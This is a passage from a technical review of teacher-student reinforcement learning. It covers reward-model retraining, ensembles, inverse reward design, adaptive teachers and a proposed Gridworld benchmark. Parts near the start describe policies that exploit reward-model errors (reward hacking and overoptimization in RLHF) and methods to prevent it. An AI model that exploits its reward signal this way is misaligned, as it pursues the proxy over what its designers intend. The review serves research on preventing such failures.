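The closest theory comes from work on language models, where the policy directly produces the reward model's data. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, split the policy's full gradient into the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed, and a second part that accounts for how the policy's outputs will change the reward model when the designers retrain it. Standard training drops the second part. The policy then exploits the reward model's errors, and retraining on the resulting data can reinforce them.

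With the second part included, the policy gives less weight to outputs that the reward model currently overestimates and more to those it underestimates. Gauthier and colleagues add an approximation of this part as a penalty, and report better-aligned responses from a 1-billion-parameter language model. The theory assumes that each retraining finds a unique best reward model, and in their small experiments the collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward. To use the idea in advising, designers would also have to predict how a student responds to advice, because the teacher influences the data only through the student.

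### Safeguards and their costs

The designers can train an ensemble of reward models on the same record and score each action pessimistically, using either the lowest prediction or the average minus a multiple of the spread. The two models from the earlier coverage example agree on A and B but predict −4 and −8 for C. If the teacher uses the lower value, its true return at $\beta = 1$ is −5.32 instead of −6.09, and this return approaches −5 as the penalty weakens.

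This works only because the two models started from different weights. Ten models that all start from zero would all predict −4, and their agreement would look like confidence, so the designers need to vary the models in ways the data don't determine. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out that larger reward models and more data also reduce the problem, but scaling up is not always feasible.

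The experimental support for ensembles is mixed. In Wolf and colleagues' four-round tests, averaging the models from successive rounds did no better than using the latest one. Taking the lowest score worked much better with larger reward models, and by the fourth round it did almost as well as pooling all the data. An ensemble also multiplies the computation needed for scoring, and pessimism makes a teacher avoid good routes that the student has not tried, such as the one over the bridge if someone had repaired it.

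**Inverse reward design with cautious planning.** Laidlaw and colleagues cite work by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) that infers the true reward from a written one and its context. Inverse reward design treats a written reward as evidence about what its designers wanted in the environment they had in mind. If $\tilde w$ holds the written weights and $w$ the intended ones,

$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto P(\tilde w \mid w)\,P(w)$$

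The likelihood $P(\tilde w \mid w)$ is high when behaviour that is good under $\tilde w$ is also good under $w$ in the original environment. A cautious planner then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return over the plausible values of $w$.

Suppose the designers wrote the training reward for streets without mud. Any mud penalty would have produced the same behaviour there, so the missing penalty is no evidence that mud is harmless. If they consider penalties from 0 to 10 plausible, the worst-case returns are −13 for A, −5 for B and −8 for C, so the cautious teacher recommends B before the student has made any trips. If mud turns out to be harmless, B returns 2 points less per trip than A, which would then return −3. The recommendation also depends on the range of penalties the designers consider plausible, and if they are very unsure about everything, the worst case gives little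 guidance.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a related method for MDPs that maximises a policy's lowest return over all rewards within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy. It requires the same bound on the angle as their stopping rule, but can select from all policies, not just those on one training path.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a KL penalty limits how much the policy can learn, and penalises the size of the policy gradient instead. This steers training towards flat optima, where the reward model is expected to be more accurate. The method may suit large language models better than a small teacher. In the three-route softmax, the gradient is zero both for a teacher that always takes B and for one that always takes C, so the penalty could not distinguish the right answer from the wrong one.

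The designers can delay the teacher's advice until the student has gathered data of its own. A student that chooses at random needs 8 trips for a 95% chance of crossing the bridge at least once, while a student that follows the original teacher needs 598. On the three routes, the delay does no harm because random choices do better than the original teacher. In a task that needs a long sequence of correct moves, a student choosing at random would gather almost no data about the later stages.

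**Unadvised exploration.** Instead of waiting, the designers can leave a share of trips without advice throughout training. Some of these trips should include random actions, because the student's own policy may already repeat what the teacher taught it. If the teacher has moved to B and the student chooses at random on a tenth of trips, the average return falls by 0.4 points per trip, and there is a 95% chance of a crossing within 89 trips. Unadvised trips also show how the student does without help, which gives an early warning of negative transfer. Random actions are unacceptable where one crossing could cause serious damage.

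If the re-optimised teacher does worse on real target rewards, the designers can restore the previous policy. This is simple and does not rely on the reward model, but it brings back the original mismatch and does not undo what the student has already learned. The designers also need a test that can detect the damage. The teacher at $\beta = 0.25$ is only 0.66 points worse than the original, and its returns vary widely between B and C, so they would need roughly 107 trips with each policy for the difference to reach two standard errors. During those trips, the student should not learn from the advice under test.

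## Tests of teachers that adapt to their students

Guo and colleagues tested a teacher that adapts when the student's reward differs from its own. Other researchers have adapted teachers to students that have different sensors or bodies, or that reach states the teacher never visits. Their experiments don't involve a reward mismatch, but they show which kinds of changes to a teacher help its student.

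### Adapting to a new reward

Guo and colleagues see two weaknesses in earlier action-advising methods. Most require the teacher to train on the student's reward beforehand, and such a teacher cannot give useful advice that departs from its existing policy. Earlier methods also pass the student's rewards straight to the teacher regardless of how the student explored, even though exploration determines what the data cover.

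Guo and colleagues write that the teacher-student literature had not considered a change of reward. Rosenstein and Barto's robotic-arm supervisor is an early exception, but that supervisor never changed. In Guo and colleagues' method, the teacher adapts its own reward function using data it collects by observing the student.

They tested the method in a Gridworld, in the Atari game Skiing and in Pacman. They report higher returns and better sample efficiency, which means that learning takes less experience. The results favour adapting the teacher, but the gains could come from better advice, from more advice, or from extra training that makes the teacher better in general. Sample efficiency also depends on whether the teacher's samples are counted, since it may need many to adapt.

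### Adapting to different sensors

In *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, the teacher has information that the student lacks, such as the exact positions of obstacles. The method starts from a known limit on how much worse than its teacher an imitating student can be:

$$J(\pi^T) - J(\pi^S) \le \frac{2\sqrt{2}\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon}$$

$r_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward, and $\epsilon$ is an upper limit on the average of $\text{KL}(\pi^T \Vert \pi^S)$ over the states the teacher visits. The bound is very loose. The returns of any two policies differ by at most $2r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below 0.00005. But it suggests that a teacher should avoid states where the student cannot match its actions.

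Ordinary imitation reduces the divergence by changing the student. This method also changes the teacher, by subtracting a multiple of $\text{KL}(\pi^T \Vert \pi^S)$ from its reward at every step. The gradient of the new objective has two parts. The first is the usual policy gradient on the penalised reward, which steers the teacher away from states where the two policies differ. The second is the gradient of the divergence itself, which moves the teacher's action probabilities directly towards the student's. This penalty keeps the teacher close to its student, unlike the KL penalty in the re-optimisation loop, which keeps a teacher close to its original policy.

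Calculating the penalty at every step would normally require simulating the student's camera image, which takes a lot of compute. The researchers therefore train a third network to predict the student's actions from the teacher's observations. Training cycles through collecting the teacher's experience, updating its policy, and matching the networks to each other on the small share of the data that includes images.

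The clearest demonstration uses a 15-by-15 maze in the middle of a 21-by-21 grid. The teacher can tell path cells from lava, but the two look the same to the student. The reward is 10 for reaching the goal and 0.5 for each new path cell, so an ordinary teacher goes through the maze, where the student cannot follow it. With the penalty, the teacher gives up the path rewards and walks around the outside. This was the only method whose student reached the goal in every test run.

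In a harder test, a simulated quadrotor had to avoid four pillars. Every teacher succeeded more than 98% of the time, but students that simply imitated a fixed teacher succeeded in 5% to 8% of flights. Sharing the network's final layers between teacher and student raised this to 38%, and adapting the teacher as well raised it to 46%. These are averages of three training runs, with standard deviations of 11 and 4 percentage points, so the gain from adapting the teacher is about 1.2 standard errors. A difference of this size would need about nine runs of each method to reach two standard errors. Behaviour changed more markedly, as the angle between the camera and the direction of flight fell from 63° to 32°, which let the student see more of the obstacles ahead.

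The evidence is stronger for a robot arm opening a drawer, where adaptation raised student success from 61% to 88% over five runs. The paper's running text gives a smaller gain of 17%. The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

| Version of the method | Student success | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation of the teacher | 61% | 18 points |
| Penalty in the reward only | 47% | 37 points |
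| Direct gradient only | 74% | 8 points |
| Both | 88% | 7 points |

Changing the teacher's reward was unreliable on its own, and most of the improvement depended on the direct gradient. That gradient requires a target policy, in this case the student's. Under a reward mismatch, the designers have no policy with the right action probabilities, so re-optimisation has to rely on the reward alone.

A teacher can also become easy to copy while still favouring the wrong action. Suppose the student chooses among the three routes at random, and the teacher maximises its training return with a penalty of weight 1 on its divergence from the student. The teacher's best policy then takes route A, which is wrong under the target reward, 88% of the time. If the student copies this policy and the teacher adapts again, the figure rises to 98% and the two policies are closer than before.

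The method also requires the teacher and student to train together, so these results do not show how easily an already trained teacher can change its policy. The drawer teacher used about 98 million interactions with the simulator, about 3 million of which included images. The researchers gave the competing methods the same number of interactions and images, counting those used to train the teacher.

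### Adapting to a different body

An action that works for the teacher may be impossible for a student with weaker motors or stiffer joints. Clark, Ryu and Mehr (2024), in *Adaptive Teaching in Heterogeneous Agents*, address this case with a teacher that gives demonstrations instead of step-by-step advice. They detect differences between the agents using surprise, which other researchers use to encourage exploration when rewards are rare. The teacher tries to maximise its own surprise at the environment while minimising the student's surprise at its demonstrations. It therefore explores new behaviour but demonstrates behaviour that suits the student's abilities.

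Clark and colleagues report that students learned better in control tasks with sparse rewards. Their method supports adapting a teacher to what its student can do. It would not correct a reward mismatch, because surprise depends on what the student expects, not on whether the outcome is good. A student that has watched the teacher take the muddy route many times will no longer find it surprising, but the route's target return is still −10.

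### Training the teacher on the student's states

A teacher may also give bad advice because the student has reached a state that the teacher never visits. Cho, Altundas and Gombolay (2026), in *Interactive Knowledge Distillation with Adaptive Teachers in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem in teams of agents. Their teacher sees the whole team, but each student sees only part of the situation. As the students explore, they reach combinations of states that are missing from the teacher's training.

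Cho and colleagues' method, HINT (Hierarchical INteractive Teacher-based transfer), uses the students' trajectories as extra training data for the teacher. A filter then removes guidance that depends on information the students don't have. In the two test environments, FireCommander and MARINE, HINT's reported success rates were 60% to 165% higher than those of leading methods for training teams online. These are relative gains, so a 165% improvement on a success rate of 20% would give 53%. They are for the full method, which combines adaptation with a hierarchical teacher and the filter.

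HINT resembles the re-optimisation loop, but its teacher learns how to act in unfamiliar states when the goal is the same. A teacher with the wrong reward also has to change its actions in familiar states, and more data from the student will help only if they show that the goal is different.

The effect of adaptation is easier to isolate in a study of language models. In *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter teacher to continue partial solutions written by a 1.7-billion-parameter student. In the usual method, on-policy distillation, the student writes a solution to a mathematics problem and the teacher scores each token (a word or part of a word). The score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for the token minus the logarithm of the student's. If the student has already made a mistake, the teacher has to score reasoning that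 it would not have started.

Ma and colleagues prepared the teacher as follows:

1. The student wrote one solution to each training problem.
2. They cut each solution at up to two random points between 15% and 85% of its length, and discarded any partial solution that already gave an answer.
3. The teacher wrote eight continuations of each partial solution, without changing the student's part. A continuation earned a reward of 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 otherwise.
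4. A policy-gradient update made the continuations with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

They repeated the last two operations for 128 updates, each using eight continuations of each of 32 partial solutions, for a total of 32,768 continuations. They clipped the probability ratios but did not use a KL penalty. When all eight continuations of a partial solution earn the same reward, they contribute nothing to the update. A teacher that succeeds 95% of the time from a given point gets all eight right 66% of the time, so the easiest problems contribute little to its training.

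The study's most useful control is a second teacher trained for the same number of updates, but on whole problems instead of partial solutions. The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy from the start | Teacher's accuracy from partial solutions | Student's accuracy, scoring only | Student's accuracy, with handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.80% | 53.66% | 39.96% | 45.33% |
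| Extra training on whole problems | 61.60% | 54.15% | 39.37% | 45.35% |
| Training on partial solutions | 60.20% | 56.70% | 41.26% | 47.65% |

Extra training on whole problems made the teacher 3.8 points more accurate but did not help the student. Training on partial solutions produced a teacher that was slightly worse at solving problems but better at teaching. Designers who judge a re-optimised teacher only by its own return could therefore choose one that teaches less well.

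The handoffs in the last column are close to action advising. The teacher takes over when its most likely next token is a word such as "Wait" or "But" and the student's five most likely tokens include no such word. It can do this at most twice per solution, for up to 256 tokens each time. In this test, handoffs raised student accuracy more than adapting the teacher did. They added 5.4 to 6.4 points across the three teachers, while replacing the original teacher with the prepared one added 1.3 points without handoffs and 2.3 with them.

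Ma and colleagues repeated one comparison with three random seeds. With handoffs, the teacher trained on partial solutions beat the one trained on whole problems by 2.1 to 2.3 points each time. That teacher also raised the accuracy of a student with 0.6 billion parameters from 29.6% to 30.8%, although the partial solutions it trained on came from the larger student. A teacher adapted to one student may therefore be useful to another of similar ability.

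The study suggests that, in the re-optimisation loop, some of the teacher's sampled trajectories should start from states in the student's record. Once a re-optimised teacher always takes route B, its own trips never enter the mud, but a student that has wandered into the mud still needs to know whether to continue or turn back.

The study doesn't show that a teacher can learn a new objective, because all the teachers and students shared the goal of correct answers. The researchers could also check each answer exactly. Leaving out the KL penalty is riskier with a learned reward model, because the teacher could exploit the reward model's errors.

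The reported GPU-hours also exclude training the teachers and generating the partial solutions. Training the student to its best checkpoint took 16.42 GPU-hours with the prepared teacher and 18.75 with the strongest competing method. The omission has little effect on this comparison because the competing method's teacher had the same number of updates, but in a comparison with the original teacher it would leave out most of the compute used for adaptation.

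### A test of re-optimisation

The three routes can be used in a small test of whether re-optimisation helps under a reward mismatch. The one-decision version has known exact results, so it is useful for checking the code. For the test itself, the routes should be paths in a Gridworld, and route B should be long enough that a beginner rarely completes it by chance. Otherwise the student will find B unaided, and no teacher will appear useful. The teacher should still take B occasionally, or a few gradient steps will barely change its policy.

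The test needs eight methods:

| Method | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| No teacher | Whether advice helps at all |
| Unchanged teacher, constant advice | The harm caused by the mismatch |
| Unchanged teacher, decaying advice | Whether phasing out the advice is enough |
| Unchanged teacher, filtered advice | Whether blocking some of the advice is enough |
| Fine-tuned teacher as the new agent | Whether a separate student is worth training |
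| Teacher trained further on its old reward | The effect of extra training alone |
| Teacher re-optimised on a learned reward | The effect of the method under test |
| Teacher re-optimised on the true target reward | The cost of errors in the reward model |

The filter can use the rule of Campbell and colleagues. The last three methods should use the unchanged teacher's decaying advice schedule, so that any difference comes from what the teacher recommends, not how often it advises. The fine-tuned teacher should get as much experience of the target task as the students do.

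The teacher with the true reward shows how well re-optimisation could work without a reward model. If it doesn't beat decaying advice, a more accurate model is unlikely to help. Its performance isn't a strict upper limit, though, because Razin and colleagues found that some learned rewards produce faster progress early in training than the true reward does.

Tests should vary the size of the mismatch and the number of gradient steps $K$ separately, because a small mismatch can take longer to correct than a large one. The table shows this for the original three-route teacher when only the mud charge in the target reward changes. The updates use the true returns, exact gradients and a step size of 1.

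| Mud charge | Best route | Teacher's loss per trip before training | Probability of B after 3 steps | Steps until B is the most likely route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.135 | 0.06 | Never |
| 3 | B | 0.935 | 0.15 | 9 |
| 7 | B | 4.535 | 0.93 | 2 |
| 12 | B | 9.035 | 0.99 | 2 |

A test that used only three steps would show that re-optimisation works very well at a charge of 7 and hardly at all at a charge of 3. A charge of 1 is a useful control because it changes the reward but not the best route, so a good method should leave the teacher's advice almost unchanged.

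Four mud charges and five values of $K$, such as 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100, give 20 combinations. Only the last three methods in the list depend on $K$. With 20 random seeds, those three need 1,200 runs and the other five need 400, which is practical in a small Gridworld. The largest value of $K$ should be high enough to reveal over-optimisation if the reward model is poor.

Test designers should decide in advance what the teacher can observe to build its reward model. In the simplest version, the teacher sees the target reward at every step the student takes. In a second version, it could see only the student's actions. Comparing it with the first would show how much of the benefit depends on seeing rewards. Combining the two versions would make a failure hard to explain, because either the inferred reward or the policy update could have caused it.

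The main result should be the student's return on the target reward when it acts without advice, tested at regular intervals throughout learning. The average across these tests shows whether the teacher reduced the experience the student needed, and the final value shows whether the teacher's influence did lasting harm. Recording the return during advised episodes separately would show what the student lost by following bad advice. The teacher's own return on the target reward is also worth recording, but only to explain the student's results.

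Every method should have the same number of settings to tune. The designers can choose the settings, including $K$, on one group of seeds and report results on another. Choosing $K$ from the final scores would give the re-optimised teacher an unfair advantage over methods with nothing to tune.

A test of an adaptive teacher should count the student's steps, the teacher's steps during re-optimisation and the episodes used to check the teacher's new policy. Suppose a student needs 100,000 real steps to reach a certain return alone and 60,000 with a re-optimised teacher, but the teacher takes 50,000 simulated steps to adapt. The student needs 40% fewer steps, but the total rises to 110,000. Re-optimisation still saves money if a simulated step costs less than 80% as much as a real one, so the designers should report the two kinds of step separately.

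If the designers already have a teacher from another task, its original training is done whichever method they choose, so it doesn't affect the comparison between methods. If they would have to train a teacher specially, that training counts toward the total for every method except learning without a teacher.
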